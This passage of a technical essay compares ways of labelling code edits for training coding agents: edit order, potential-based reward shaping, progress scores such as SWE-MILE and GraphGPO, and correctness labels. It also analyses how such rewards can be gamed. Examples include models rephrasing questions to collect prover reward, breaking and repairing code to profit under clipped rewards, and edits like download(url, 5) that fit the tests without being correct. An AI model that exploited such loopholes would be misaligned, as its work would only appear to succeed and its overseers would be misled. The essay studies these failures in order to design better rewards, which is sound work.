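| Replace a repeated condition with a function | 4.1 | 3.5 | 4.4 | 3.8 |

The reported 25.11% reduction in time is the average of six percentage reductions. Three of the six comparisons are statistically significant, but only the two for kitty remain so after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. The kitty reductions are large, about 36% and 50%, but they come from the commit that is also the paper's motivating example.

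These results are also hard to attribute to edit order. The kitty code has several functions with nearly identical names, and the unfiltered assistants often suggested changing the wrong one. One student who used Claude Code without the filter spent about 60% of the editing time on debugging. A filter that removed wrong edits would have helped these students regardless of the order of the correct ones. The third task consists of 14 similar replacements that can be made in almost any order, so ordering them could not help much.

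### Natural edits that are wrong

The filter also makes two kinds of mistake that matter for using naturalness as a label. One comes from checking only the last edit. If a developer makes edit A and then edit B, the filter holds back C and D because B suggests neither, even though A suggests both. Liu and colleagues describe the same failure in a commit to the home-automation project Home Assistant. A labeller can avoid it by checking every earlier edit, as the definition of Succ requires.

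The other mistake is harder to repair. In a commit to the chat program Zulip, a developer removed an import of a class and was about to rename the class. Cursor suggested deleting it. EditFlow did not filter this out, since deleting a class is a natural step after removing its import, but the suggestion was wrong because the developer wanted to keep the class under a new name. Naturalness depends on the developer's intention, and the last edit may fit several intentions equally well. A reward model trained on naturalness labels could learn to score a familiar next edit above one that serves the task.

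### A model working alone

When a model writes a whole program by itself, it doesn't interrupt a developer with suggestions, so natural order matters mainly to people who watch the work in progress or read it afterwards.

Readers benefit at least somewhat from a sensible order. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) describes an experiment with 106 participants in which reviewers were 64% more likely to find a bug in the first file of a change than in the last. The paper's own analysis of 330,343 pull requests found a smaller difference. In that analysis, 56.7% of the files in first position were later involved in a bug fix, compared with 61.5% of those in thirtieth. Some of this difference may arise because only large changes have a thirtieth file. In *Breaking the Alphabet* (2026), a survey of 1,355 developers, only 10.2% considered the usual alphabetical order of files the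 best for review.

But a reviewer sees the edits in whatever order the tool displays them. A model could write the documentation of `fetch` first, then the call, then the definition, and still present the definition at the top. Helping the reader is a reason to sort the finished edits, but not to mark any of them as wrong.

Someone who monitors a model while it works has a stronger reason to want a natural order. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a language model that doesn't have to write from left to right. When the model writes code, it often settles the core logic first and later fills in variables and comments that belong further up. If future models reason extensively in such an order, people may have to work harder to trace which parts led to which. The order can still be informative because it shows how the model assembled its answer.

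An order that suits people may also be a poor one for a model. Kim and colleagues trained a small model to choose which segment of a solution to write next, and it outperformed a left-to-right model on grade-school mathematics with the same amount of computation. The two models differ in more than order, so the result shows only that a less familiar order need not reduce performance. *AutoIndexer* does not require human edit histories, though real histories can help when adapting the model to a particular task.

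Models choose different steps from people when they aren't told which step to take. In *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization*, Gyevnár and DeDeo (2026) replayed more than 6,000 commits from nine projects in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. At each point they told Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 to "take the next step" and compared the result with the human authors' next commit. The models tended to work on gaps that the human authors had marked as unfinished. Definitions with such a marker made up 59% to 92% of the models' modifications, compared with 19% of the humans'.

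The study partly supports EditFlow's premise. People tend to follow connections through the code. Of the definitions they edited, 62% had a direct link to another definition edited in the same commit, compared with 18% to 31% for the models. But 38% of the definitions people edited had no such link, so a labeller who required one would reject many ordinary human edits.

Some of the models' choices were probably mistakes for a reason that has little to do with what feels natural. Developers may leave a gap open because they expect to restate the theorem around it. When a model chose to work on a marked gap, developers later changed the theorem's statement in 25% to 48% of cases, depending on the model. Much of that work was probably premature. A labeller could mark it down because someone would have to redo it, without asking whether a human would have done it next.

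## Scoring how much closer an edit brings the program to completion

A labeller can score an edit by its progress, meaning how much closer it brings the program to completion. The label is a number, which may be zero or negative. An edit that a developer finds natural and a linter accepts may still make no progress.

Such numbers could help people train coding agents. GRPO, a common training method, runs a model several times on the same task and compares the results. Every step in a run gets the same credit, which *ProAS* (2026) calls the "dilemma of uniform credit assignment". If a run updates `fetch` correctly and then breaks another function, training discourages the good edits along with the bad one.

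### Rewards that cancel around a loop

Rewarding progress can go wrong. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm gave a simulated cyclist extra reward for moving towards its goal. It learned to ride in circles because it received the reward each time it approached the goal and no penalty for moving away.

Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 how to prevent this. They attach a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state s, and reward a step from s to s′ with

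F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is a discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1 the reward is simply the change in potential. When we add up the rewards along a run, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes:

(Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … + (Φ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)) = Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

The total depends only on the first and last states, so it is the same for every order of edits between them and every way of dividing the change into edits. A model that adds `timeout` and then removes it earns nothing overall, whereas the tolerant distance rule would label both edits positive.

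Suppose a change to `fetch` works if it passes two hidden tests. The first checks that the function respects a time limit, which needs edits A and B. The second checks that the updated call times out after five seconds, which needs A, B and C. The potential is the number of these tests that pass. The table shows the score for each edit.

| Order | A earns | B earns | C earns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
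| A, B, C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| B, C, A | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| C, B, A | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The total is the same for every order, but the labels on single edits vary. Edit B scores from 0 to 2 depending on when it comes, because the credit for a test goes to whichever edit completes the set of edits that test needs. Edit A scores 0 in the two orders that keep the program running, although both tests depend on it. Edit D, the documentation, scores 0 in every position.

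A labeller could average each edit's score over all six orders, which gives A and B 5/6 each and C 1/3, while D still gets 0. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value. It treats A and B alike, but it requires running the tests on every combination of edits, which means 256 program states for a commit with eight hunks.

The choice of potential matters more than the formula. If Φ is minus the number of missing edits, A, B, C and D each earn 1 regardless of the order in which they are made. Unlike tests, though, this potential requires a known finished program, as the earlier distance rule did.

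### What the 1999 guarantee requires

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that adding a potential-based reward to a task's own reward leaves the best policies unchanged. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), this holds for tasks that go on forever or that end in an absorbing state, which the learner can't leave. A poor potential may still slow learning.

The potential has to be zero when a task ends. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each reward adds a potential that the next reward subtracts, but no reward follows the last step to subtract the final potential. For `fetch`, handing in the finished program would therefore have to give a reward of −2, which cancels the total reward from the edits.

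Leaving the final potential in place can change which model looks best. Suppose a finished program earns 1, and the final potential adds up to 0.2 in proportion to the share of hidden tests that pass. A model that completes half its tasks and leaves the rest untouched averages 0.60. A model that completes only 45% but passes nine in ten hidden tests on the rest averages about 0.64, so it scores higher despite finishing fewer programs.

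Discounting adds another complication. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) gives the total reward for a run of H steps as

R′ = R + γᴴΦ(s_H) − Φ(s₀)

where R is the task's own reward. The order of the edits still makes no difference, but their number does. With γ = 0.9, the two tests add 2 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 1.31 if the developer makes four edits, and 2 × 0.9³ ≈ 1.46 if A and B go into one.

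If every final potential is zero, all runs that fail to reach the goal get the same total reward, so a model that got `fetch` half working scores no better than one that did nothing. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) therefore keeps non-zero final potentials. This speeds up learning but gives up the guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

### Progress as a better chance of success

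Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, define progress without tests of unfinished work. They take a model, the prover, and ask how likely it is to reach a correct answer from the current state. A step's progress is the change in that probability:

A^μ(s, a) = Q^μ(s, a) − V^μ(s)

Here μ is the prover, V^μ(s) is its chance of success from state s, and Q^μ(s, a) is its chance after taking step a from that state. Reinforcement learning researchers call the difference Q^μ(s, a) − V^μ(s) the advantage of the step. They estimate both chances as they would for a Monte Carlo label, but the advantage measures how much the step changed the chance of success, rather than the chance itself as the label does.

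The distinction matters when a search can keep only a few unfinished solutions. In one example, a step from a promising state lowers the chance of success by 0.05, while a step from a weaker state raises it by 0.20. Ranking by chance of success alone keeps the first step and discards the second.

The chance of success is a potential function, so the progress scores of successive edits telescope. In a run that ends in a correct program, they sum to 1 − V^μ(s₀), whatever the order of the edits. But each edit's score depends on the prover. If, after edit A, the prover often fails to use `timeout` in the body but always updates the call, B will score high and C will score almost nothing.

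A prover that always succeeds scores every step zero, because its chance of success is 1 before and after the step. The same happens with a prover that nearly always fails. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of finishing `fetch` from the old program and a 40% chance after edit A. We can make a stronger prover by giving the model K attempts and counting a success if any of them works, which turns a chance of q into 1 − (1 − q)ᴷ.

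| Prover | Chance before A | Chance after A | Progress from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 attempt | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.200 |
| 4 attempts | 0.590 | 0.870 | 0.280 |
| 32 attempts | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.001 |

Four attempts separate the two states better than one, but 32 attempts hardly separate them. Setlur and colleagues found the same pattern on mathematics problems. When they used progress to guide a search by a two-billion-parameter model, a prover with four attempts worked better than provers with two or 32. For a 27-billion-parameter model, a weaker nine-billion-parameter model worked better as the prover than the 27-billion-parameter model itself.

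Using the model being trained as its own prover adds nothing in reinforcement learning, because the usual methods already calculate that model's advantages from the outcome. Setlur and colleagues therefore score each step by the trained model's own chance of success plus a weighted measure of progress under a different prover. Compared with outcome reward alone, this raised test accuracy by more than 7% and made training about six times as sample-efficient. When they rewarded each step by a strong prover's chance of success, rather than by how much the step changed that chance, models learned to keep rephrasing the question, because the prover could still solve the problem after each rephrasing. A programming model might similarly learn to add harmless comments.

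This method doesn't inherit the 1999 guarantee, because each step gets credit for its own progress but not for the progress that follows. A prover that ranks steps very differently from the model being trained can push that model in the wrong direction, so under Setlur and colleagues' theory, a good prover distinguishes steps well without disagreeing too much with the model. All their main experiments used mathematics, where a model adds steps to a solution and can't delete them, so the evidence for programs that a model can edit freely is indirect.

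### Measuring the distance to a successful run

A labeller can also estimate progress from the runs that training already produces. Cheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution*, present GraphGPO, which merges identical states across all runs of a task into one graph. Each step becomes an arrow between two states. The distance d(s) is the length of the shortest path in the graph from s to success, even if the path switches between runs. A step a from s to s′ then earns

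R(s, a, s′) = r · ω^(d(s′) + c)

where r is the reward for success, ω is a number between 0 and 1, and c is the cost of the step, which they set to 1. A step that leads closer to success earns more. GraphGPO then compares only the steps that leave the same state, subtracting their average reward and dividing by their standard deviation.

Suppose three successful runs make the edits A, B, C; A, C, B; and A, D, B, C. After A, edits B and C each lead to a state one edit from success, while D leads to a state two edits away. The standardised scores are +0.71 each for B and C and −1.41 for D. The interchangeable edits B and C get equal credit, which they did not get from the test count. But GraphGPO penalises D, the documentation edit, as a detour, because the program passes the tests without it.

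The tie also depends on which runs succeed. If only one run makes edit C after A, and that run later fails for an unrelated reason, the graph contains no path from the state after C to success. GraphGPO gives states without such a path a distance one greater than the longest finite distance in the graph. If B is the only alternative, B then scores +1 and C scores −1, although C is just as good. Standardising also hides the size of a difference, since two unequal steps always score +1 and −1, whether the worse one wastes one edit or twenty.

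Cheng and colleagues tested GraphGPO on text-based household tasks (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The fairest comparison is with GiGPO, an earlier method that also groups identical states but scores steps by how their runs ended. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the success rate on household tasks was 92.7% for GraphGPO and 90.9% for GiGPO, and in shopping it was 78.7% and 73.8%. The gap was largest in Sokoban, where a three-billion-parameter model reached 87.0% with GraphGPO and 76.9% with GiGPO. A Sokoban player can push a box into a corner and never get it out, so a single step can make the puzzle unsolvable. Text edits are rarely irreversible in this way, so distances may be less useful for code.

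Identical states are also hard to find in code, because two runs seldom produce exactly the same files. *SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adapts GraphGPO to software by treating two states as equal if the same numbers of old and new tests pass and the model has seen the same relevant files. This brings back the problem with edit A, which changes no test result. The program appears to stay in the same state, so A looks like a wasted step. If the model then makes edits B and C, GraphGPO's formula gives A a score of −1 and B a score of +1, although B would have failed without A.

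### Files found and tests passed

SWE-MILE, Cui and colleagues' own method, is the most direct application of potentials to coding agents so far. It combines two potentials for the task of fixing reported issues in existing projects.

The first measures how many of the relevant files the agent has seen. Each file f has an exposure score q_f of 0 if the agent hasn't come across it, 0.2 if its path has appeared in search results, and 1 if the agent has seen its contents. The score never falls, so reading a file twice earns nothing extra. The potential is the average over the set H of relevant files:

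Φ_nav = (1/|H|) Σ q_f

This potential depends on what the agent has read so far, which the code alone doesn't record. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends the 1999 guarantee to potentials that depend on the history of states, so that dependence isn't a problem in itself. The list of relevant files is less reliable, because it comes from the dataset's annotations or from the files that a reference solution changed. An agent that sets the time limit on a shared connection object, in a file the reference solution didn't change, gets no credit for finding that file.

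The second potential measures the state of the tests. Let p be the share of initially failing target tests that now pass, and b the share of initially passing tests that now fail. Then

Φ_test = p − 0.1 · [b > 0] − 0.5b

where the bracket is 1 if any old test has broken and 0 otherwise. The fixed penalty of 0.1 ensures that one broken test still matters in a project with thousands. The full potential is 0.05 Φ_nav + 0.2 Φ_test.

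Suppose `fetch` has two hidden tests and ten old ones, four of which call the function. Starting with edit B breaks those four, so Φ_test falls to −0.1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = −0.3. Edit A then repairs them and makes the first hidden test pass, which raises Φ_test to 0.5, and edit C raises it to 1. The edits score −0.3, +0.8 and +0.5 in this order, compared with 0, +0.5 and +0.5 in the order A, B, C. Both orders total 1, but B's negative score in the first shows the labeller that it broke something.

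Cui and colleagues run the tests after every edit in a second copy of the project, which replays each edit while the agent continues to work in the first. This added about two seconds to a run in which the model spent an average of 327 seconds generating text. Testing every edit is harder for whole new projects, where a single run of the tests took 309 seconds on average.

### How well progress scores train coding agents

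Cui and colleagues compared SWE-MILE with several other methods, including one that scores progress with a written rubric. In *SWE-TRACE* (Han, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a language model lists what a good solution to each issue should involve, such as the files and functions to change, a coherent pattern of finding, editing and checking, and a reasonable number of steps. A reward model then scores each run against the list. A failing run receives a reward of (1 − g)s and a passing run receives g + (1 − g)s, where s is the run's score and g is a number between 0.5 and 1. No failing run can therefore receive a higher reward than a passing one.

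Han and colleagues call this a process reward, but during reinforcement learning it scores only completed runs, and GRPO gives every step in a run the same credit. It can favour a familiar order of stages, as AgentLens does, but it doesn't label edits. In their experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model, it raised the share of issues solved from 61.1% with outcome reward alone to 63.5%.

They do score single steps when they prepare training examples. Several candidate actions compete at each step, and the winner has the highest value of

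λ₁Δ_test + λ₂Δ_scope + λ₃Δ_patch + λ₄Δ_info − λ₅C_tok − λ₆C_red

An edit earns credit for improving test results, getting closer to the relevant functions, agreeing with a hidden repair, and providing useful debugging information. It loses credit for text length and repetition. A temporary line that prints a variable can earn credit, whereas the shortest-path rule rejected it. However, rewarding agreement with the hidden repair favours one solution over others. Training on these selected and shortened runs instead of ordinary successful ones raised the 30-billion-parameter model's score from 56.4% to 59.2%, before any reinforcement learning.

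The table gives Cui and colleagues' results for a nine-billion-parameter model on two sets of real software issues. The percentages are averages over four attempts.

| Training | SWE-bench Verified, solved | SWE-bench Pro, solved | Turns per issue, Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 53.6% | 30.8% | 79.6 |
| Outcome reward (GRPO) | 58.2% | 33.9% | 113.5 |
| GraphGPO | 59.9% | 35.1% | 91.4 |
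| SWE-TRACE | 60.5% | 36.6% | 117.3 |
| SWE-MILE | 63.8% | 39.3% | 81.8 |

SWE-MILE does best on both benchmarks, without the extra turns that outcome reward encourages. It also does best at writing whole projects from a specification. On NL2Repo-Bench, a larger model scored 33.1 with SWE-MILE, compared with 28.0 with outcome reward and 30.9 with SWE-TRACE. These models are small by current standards, and Cui and colleagues list a score of 96.0% on SWE-bench Verified for Claude Opus 5. Progress scores may help less when a model already solves nearly every task.

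The comparison probably makes SWE-MILE look somewhat better than it is. Cui and colleagues built their own versions of the competing methods. Their GraphGPO had to use the coarse test counts that make edit A look useless, and their SWE-TRACE used an off-the-shelf language model as judge instead of a specially trained one. They also report each method's best checkpoint, which favours methods whose scores fluctuate during training.

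Removing parts of SWE-MILE gives cleaner evidence because everything else stays the same. "Backward credit" passes part of each reward back to the steps before it.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 63.8% | 39.3% |
| No file potential | 62.0% | 38.0% |
| No backward credit | 61.4% | 38.3% |
| No test potential | 60.7% | 35.8% |
| None of the three | 59.4% | 34.7% |

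Progress credit accounts for 4.4 of the 10.2 points that the full method gains over the base model on SWE-bench Verified, and the tests contribute more than the files. Performance rose and then fell as Cui and colleagues increased the weights on progress, with the sharpest drop when they overweighted the tests.

### Whether order stops mattering

If each edit's score is purely the change in potential it produces, the total score doesn't depend on the order of the edits or on how the work is divided into them. SWE-MILE departs from this rule in several places, and each departure makes some orders or divisions score higher than others.

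When the task is to write a whole project, the potential is the number of passing tests. Cui and colleagues clip the reward so that an edit can earn at most 3 and lose at most 6, before a scaling factor of 0.1. This keeps a single edit from receiving a huge reward, but it also favours splitting the work into small edits. An edit that makes six tests pass earns 3, while two edits that make three tests pass each earn 6 together. Adding the file that lets a package load might make 200 tests pass at once, and it would earn no more than a fix for three.

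Clipping also lets a model raise its total score by breaking code and then repairing it. An edit that breaks twelve tests scores −6, while four edits that each repair three of them score 12 in total. Cui and colleagues' argument that potential differences prevent such gains holds only without clipping. The damage is limited because the breaking edit still scores about −4.1 after receiving backward credit for four immediate repairs. Training would therefore discourage that edit, but it would also reward repairs that were needed only because of it.

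As a shortcut, SWE-MILE may test only the last state when consecutive edits change the same files, and divide the gain equally among those edits. A and B both change the definition of `fetch`, so they could get credit for half a test each instead of 0 and 1. This is arguably fairer to A, but whether it happens depends on which files the code is in.

Backward credit affects order more directly. If r_t is the change in potential at step t, the step's credit, leaving out a penalty for badly formatted output, is

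C_t = r_t + 0.2 × (0.9 r_{t+1} + 0.9² r_{t+2} + …)

Measured in passing tests, the order A, B, C has gains of 0, 1 and 1. Edit A gets 0.34, B gets 1.18 and C gets 1, for a total of 2.52. The order A, C, B has gains of 0, 0 and 2, for a total of 2.68. A later gain adds more to the total because more earlier steps also get credit for it. A test that starts passing at the first step adds 1 to the run's total, while one that starts passing late in a long run adds nearly 2.8.

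The 1999 guarantee also assumes that the learner judges each step by the sum of that step's reward and all later rewards. SWE-MILE instead adds C_t to the outcome advantage, which is the run's result minus the average result of the other runs on the same task. The table compares the two calculations for a developer who has made edit A and is choosing the next one.

| Next edit | Edits after that | Own and all later rewards | SWE-MILE credit |
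|---|---|---|---|
| B | C, D | 2 | 1.18 |
| C | B, D | 2 | 0.36 |
| D | B, C | 2 | 0.34 |

The full sum scores all three edits equally, which is right if only the finished program matters. SWE-MILE scores B highest because B makes a test pass immediately. It also gives the documentation nearly as much credit as the call, even though the tests need only the call of the two, because backward credit goes to whatever came before a gain, whether or not it contributed.

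With the weights for issue fixing, each test in this example counts for 0.1, so the gap between B and C is about 0.08, which is small next to an outcome advantage that can reach 1. But Cui and colleagues sample sixteen runs per task, and if fifteen succeed, each successful run has an outcome advantage of only 0.07. The preference for B is then the stronger signal. This does no harm with `fetch`, but on a harder task the same preference for immediate gains could favour a shortcut that passes one test now over groundwork that would later pass them all. Only the outcome advantage would counter it.

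SWE-MILE therefore lacks the guarantee, even though its potentials have the right form. Its final potential is also not zero, so partly finished programs keep their credit. GraphGPO lacks the guarantee too, because it standardises its scores within each state. Its distances also change as the model changes, whereas the established theory that Bahrpeyma (2026) reviews in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* covers potentials that stay fixed.

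Cui and colleagues avoid the serious mistake of standardising progress rewards across all the steps in a group of runs. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes agents whose training collapsed under this scheme, although the rewards were potential differences that telescoped. With four runs of up to 50 steps, the calculation pools about 200 rewards. If one is positive and the rest are zero, its standardised score is about 14, whereas the highest possible score when standardising four whole-run totals is below 2. The paper measured step scores of 5 to 9 in either direction, so the progress reward could dominate training even though its sum over any run stayed small.

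Without clipping, SWE-MILE would regain neutrality if later rewards counted in full instead of being multiplied by the factors 0.2 and 0.9. Each step's credit would then be the final potential minus the potential before the step, and B, C and D would tie. But the credit would no longer show which edit made a test pass. It would only distinguish runs by where they ended, which outcome reward already does more coarsely.

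## Where progress labels and correctness labels disagree

The documentation edit D in the `fetch` example is a good edit, but it gets no credit when progress means passing tests. A correctness label, unlike a progress label, records whether an edit is right for the program at that point, meaning that it correctly does what it is meant to do and breaks nothing that worked before. The two kinds of label agree in simple cases, but when they disagree, the choice between them affects what a model learns.

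### Five edits with conflicting labels

```diff
-fetch(url) downloads a page.
+fetch(url, timeout) downloads a page.    # D: update the documentation

-page = fetch(link)
+page = fetch(link, timeout=5)            # C, made before A

-def fetch(url):
+def fetch(url, timeout=None):            # A, in a run that later fails

-    return download(url)
+    return download(url, 5)              # ignores the parameter

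-connection = Connection()
+connection = Connection(timeout=5)       # the alternative design
```

Suppose one old test runs the line that calls `fetch`, and there are two hidden tests. The first hidden test calls `fetch` with a five-second limit, and the second checks that the program's page load times out after five seconds. The progress label is the change in the number of passing tests.

| Edit | Correctness label | Progress label |
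|---|---|---|
| D | correct | 0 |
| C before A | wrong, because the call now fails | −1, and A then earns +1 |
| A in a run that later fails | correct | 0 |
| `download(url, 5)`, after A and C | wrong | +2 |
| `Connection(timeout=5)` | correct | +1, with no way to earn the other point |

Training a model on these progress labels does not encourage edit D, and the model may neglect documentation altogether. A model trained on correctness labels would make the edit, but it might also keep rewording the documentation, since each new wording is as correct as the last.

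When C comes before A, both labels penalize C, but A then adds the lost point back to the progress total. Both orders therefore have the same total, so training on it doesn't teach a model to prefer either one. Training on correctness labels would teach the model to add the parameter before using it. If "correct" only means that someone can still finish the program, C is correct and the two labels disagree about it.

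Suppose that in the failing run, the model makes edit A, then writes `download(url, timeout * 1000)` and stops. Every old call now fails, because Python can't multiply `None` by 1,000. Edit A was still sound, but the test count gives it 0, and GRPO would discourage it along with the rest of the run.

Cheng and colleagues counted how often outcomes were misleading in this way early in training on simulated household tasks. Each task had eight runs of at most 50 steps. About 22.0% of steps in failed runs made progress towards the goal, while about 65.3% of steps in successful runs did not. If a progress step is one that shortens the distance in their graph, the successful runs were at least 2.9 times as long as the shortest known routes.

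These figures are a strong argument against judging steps by outcome alone, but they don't measure how many steps were wrong. An agent that looks for a cup in an empty cupboard has made a sensible choice, even though the graph, built after the runs, shows no progress. Correctness labels can also differ from outcomes. In the main phase of Lightman and colleagues' data collection, 74.1% of the labelled steps were correct, but only 13.2% of the solutions ended correctly. The researchers had selected convincing wrong solutions, so the gap is larger than in an ordinary sample.

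Rewarding every step that looks sound can reward wrong solutions. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) describes a model that had to maximise (wx + xy + yz)/(w² + x² + y² + z²) for positive numbers. The model assumed that all four numbers were equal and answered 3/4, although the maximum is about 0.81. Its reasoning was otherwise orderly, and its process score was 0.736. The paper's method subtracts the average score of all failed attempts at the same problem, here 0.643, which leaves a bonus of 0.093. Some failed attempts can then score better than others, but the bonuses for all failed attempts average zero.

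The edit `download(url, 5)` passes both hidden tests because five seconds is the only limit they use. It ignores any other limit and applies the five-second limit to old calls that should have no limit. Progress labels would teach a model to write code that fits the tests, and some of the Lucky Passes came about in the same way. Only a stricter test or someone reading the code would catch the mistake.

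The connection edit is correct and makes the page load time out when it should. But one hidden test calls `fetch` with a `timeout` argument, so this design can never pass both hidden tests. A model trained on these progress labels would learn to predict which design the tests require. A labeller judging correctness would accept either design, as long as they don't compare the edit with a reference.

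### Checking an edit without finishing the program

A reviewer can see that `download(url, 5)` ignores its parameter by reading the edit and a few lines around it, without finishing the program. Unlike this verdict, Monte Carlo labels depend on which model finishes the program, just as progress scores depend on the prover. According to *SCAN* (2025), a reward model trained on Monte Carlo labels estimates the completing model's chance of success rather than whether the current step is correct.

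In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) measured how much step labels depend on the model that produces them. They had two models label the steps of 1,000 mathematical solutions by completing the solution from each step, and the hard labels matched on only 79% of the steps. Agreement fell as the solutions got longer, so it may also be low for long editing sessions.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, argue that Monte Carlo labeling conflates a step's present correctness with future success. The model that completes the solution can reach the right answer from a wrong step, or the wrong answer from a right one. They trained reward models on labels from different sources and tested them in two ways. In ProcessBench, the reward model must find the first wrong step in a solution, if there is one,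 and the F1 score combines accuracy on solutions with and without errors. In the other test, the reward model picks the best of eight solutions.

| Source of labels | Training samples | F1 for finding errors | Correct picks, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Human labels were much better for finding errors, despite the smaller dataset. Monte Carlo labels did best on the easiest of the four problem sets, with an F1 of 74.0, but fell to 19.8 on the hardest, where human labels scored 44.3.

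The ranking reverses in the last column. Zhang and colleagues suggest that picking solutions by their final answers favours a reward model that tolerates bad steps leading to good answers. That is plausible, but the differences are at most one point, and taking the most common of the eight answers scored 66.2%, higher than all three. The results show that Monte Carlo labels are poor at locating errors, but give little evidence about which labels lead to more correct answers.

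*Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) provides some evidence from programming too. It labels steps in writing tests that expose bugs, marking a step positive if the estimated chance of success after it is high enough relative to the chance before it. The researchers reviewed 450 of these labels by hand and corrected 46, or about 10%. They were checking existing labels, so people labeling the steps independently might have disagreed more often.

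Local checks can also be wrong. *LeanPRM* (2026) translates each step of a mathematical argument into Lean and labels the step correct if Lean accepts the translation. In one example, it labels a step incorrect even though the step correctly uses the fact that x − y divides xᵐ − yᵐ, because the translation cites the library's version of this fact in a form that Lean rejects. A linter with an outdated list of functions could reject a correct edit for the same reason.

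### Steps that are correct but idle

The three labels in Lightman and colleagues' dataset, PRM800K, combine correctness with progress. According to their instructions, a step is neutral if it is appropriate, reasonable, correct and easy to verify. It is positive if it also moves towards the solution, and every other step is negative. Edit D would be neutral if the task is to pass the tests, and positive if the task includes the documentation.

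They began by building some solutions one step at a time, continuing from a randomly chosen positive step, or from a neutral one if no step was positive. Many solutions got stuck in endless neutral steps that were reasonable but hardly advanced the solution. They then switched to labelling whole solutions written in advance. The stuck solutions are good evidence that correctness alone is a poor guide to choosing the next step.

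How neutral steps were counted mattered much less when the reward model only chose among finished solutions. Counting them as negative instead of positive lowered the share of correct picks by 0.8 points. An idle step does no harm in a finished solution, but a model that is still writing can keep producing idle steps until it runs out of time.

Setlur and colleagues go further and argue that a model may need repetitive or even incorrect steps to discover an answer. For example, a programmer might deliberately make `fetch` return nothing to see which parts of the program depend on it. A correctness label would discourage this experiment. So would a test count, because, like the distance rule, it doesn't measure what the programmer learns.

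Measuring progress also avoids asking labellers whether a step helps, which they find difficult to judge. *PRO-Step* (2026), which studies models that search for information before they answer, compared one model's step labels with those of frontier models. Kappa was 0.82 for whether an answer was correct and 0.52 for the quality of a search. For whether a piece of reasoning added useful information, it was 0.12, barely above chance, although such steps made up only 10% of the sample. Asking a judge whether an edit "helps" may therefore give an unreliable answer. Running tests gives a repeatable answer, though it leaves out edits like D.

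### What "first error" means when edits can be undone

Many datasets label steps only up to the first error. Lightman and colleagues did this partly to save labour and partly to simplify the comparison with outcome labels, since the step labels then add only the location of the first mistake. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) follows the convention because correctness may become ambiguous after an error. If a calculation uses a wrong number, a later step can be valid arithmetic and still give a wrong result.

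Other researchers do label the later steps. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) marks all of them as incorrect. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) labels each prefix, meaning the solution up to a given step, by whether it contains an error, so once one prefix does, every longer one does too. *BioPRM* (2026), which checks laboratory protocols, allows a correct step to follow a wrong one.

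Yang and colleagues wrote rules for judging steps in self-correcting solutions, and suggest that the rules also suit coding. Under these rules, a step that builds on an earlier mistake is incorrect ("error propagation"), while a step that repairs the mistake or starts a new, sound approach is correct ("error cessation").

Suppose a model changes `fetch` in the order C, D, A, B, and the program has to run after every edit. The finished program is correct, but the labels depend on the convention.

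| Convention | C | D | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first error | wrong | no label | no label | no label |
| Everything from the first error on is wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Error propagation and cessation | wrong | undecided | correct | correct |
| Judge each edit separately | wrong | correct | correct | correct |

Marking everything after C as wrong penalises the edit that repairs the program. Stopping at C avoids this, but it removes every example of a repair from the training data. The rules for propagation and cessation handle A well, but they don't determine how to label D, the documentation update, because it neither repairs the broken call nor builds on it.

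Monte Carlo labeling may not mark any step as the first error, because a competent model can recover whether it starts with edit B or edit C.

Even in mathematics, the location of the first error depends on a convention. *LeanPRM* marks the first step that lacks a justification, whereas ProcessBench counts a missing justification only if it affects the validity of the solution. At three points in one training run, the model flagged a step before the one marked in ProcessBench 158, 236 and 379 times. *LeanPRM* attributes most of its gap on ProcessBench to the different conventions, but does not test this explanation. Edit C raises the same question, because nothing justifies the new argument when the edit is made, but the finished program is valid.

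Existing reward models often mark down work that contains a repair. Yang and colleagues tested three of them on solutions with correct final answers. The models labeled 98%, 79% and 93% of the error-free solutions as correct, but only 88%, 27% and 59% of those containing a mistake that was later fixed. Training on data without repairs is a likely cause, though the corrected solutions may also have been harder to follow.

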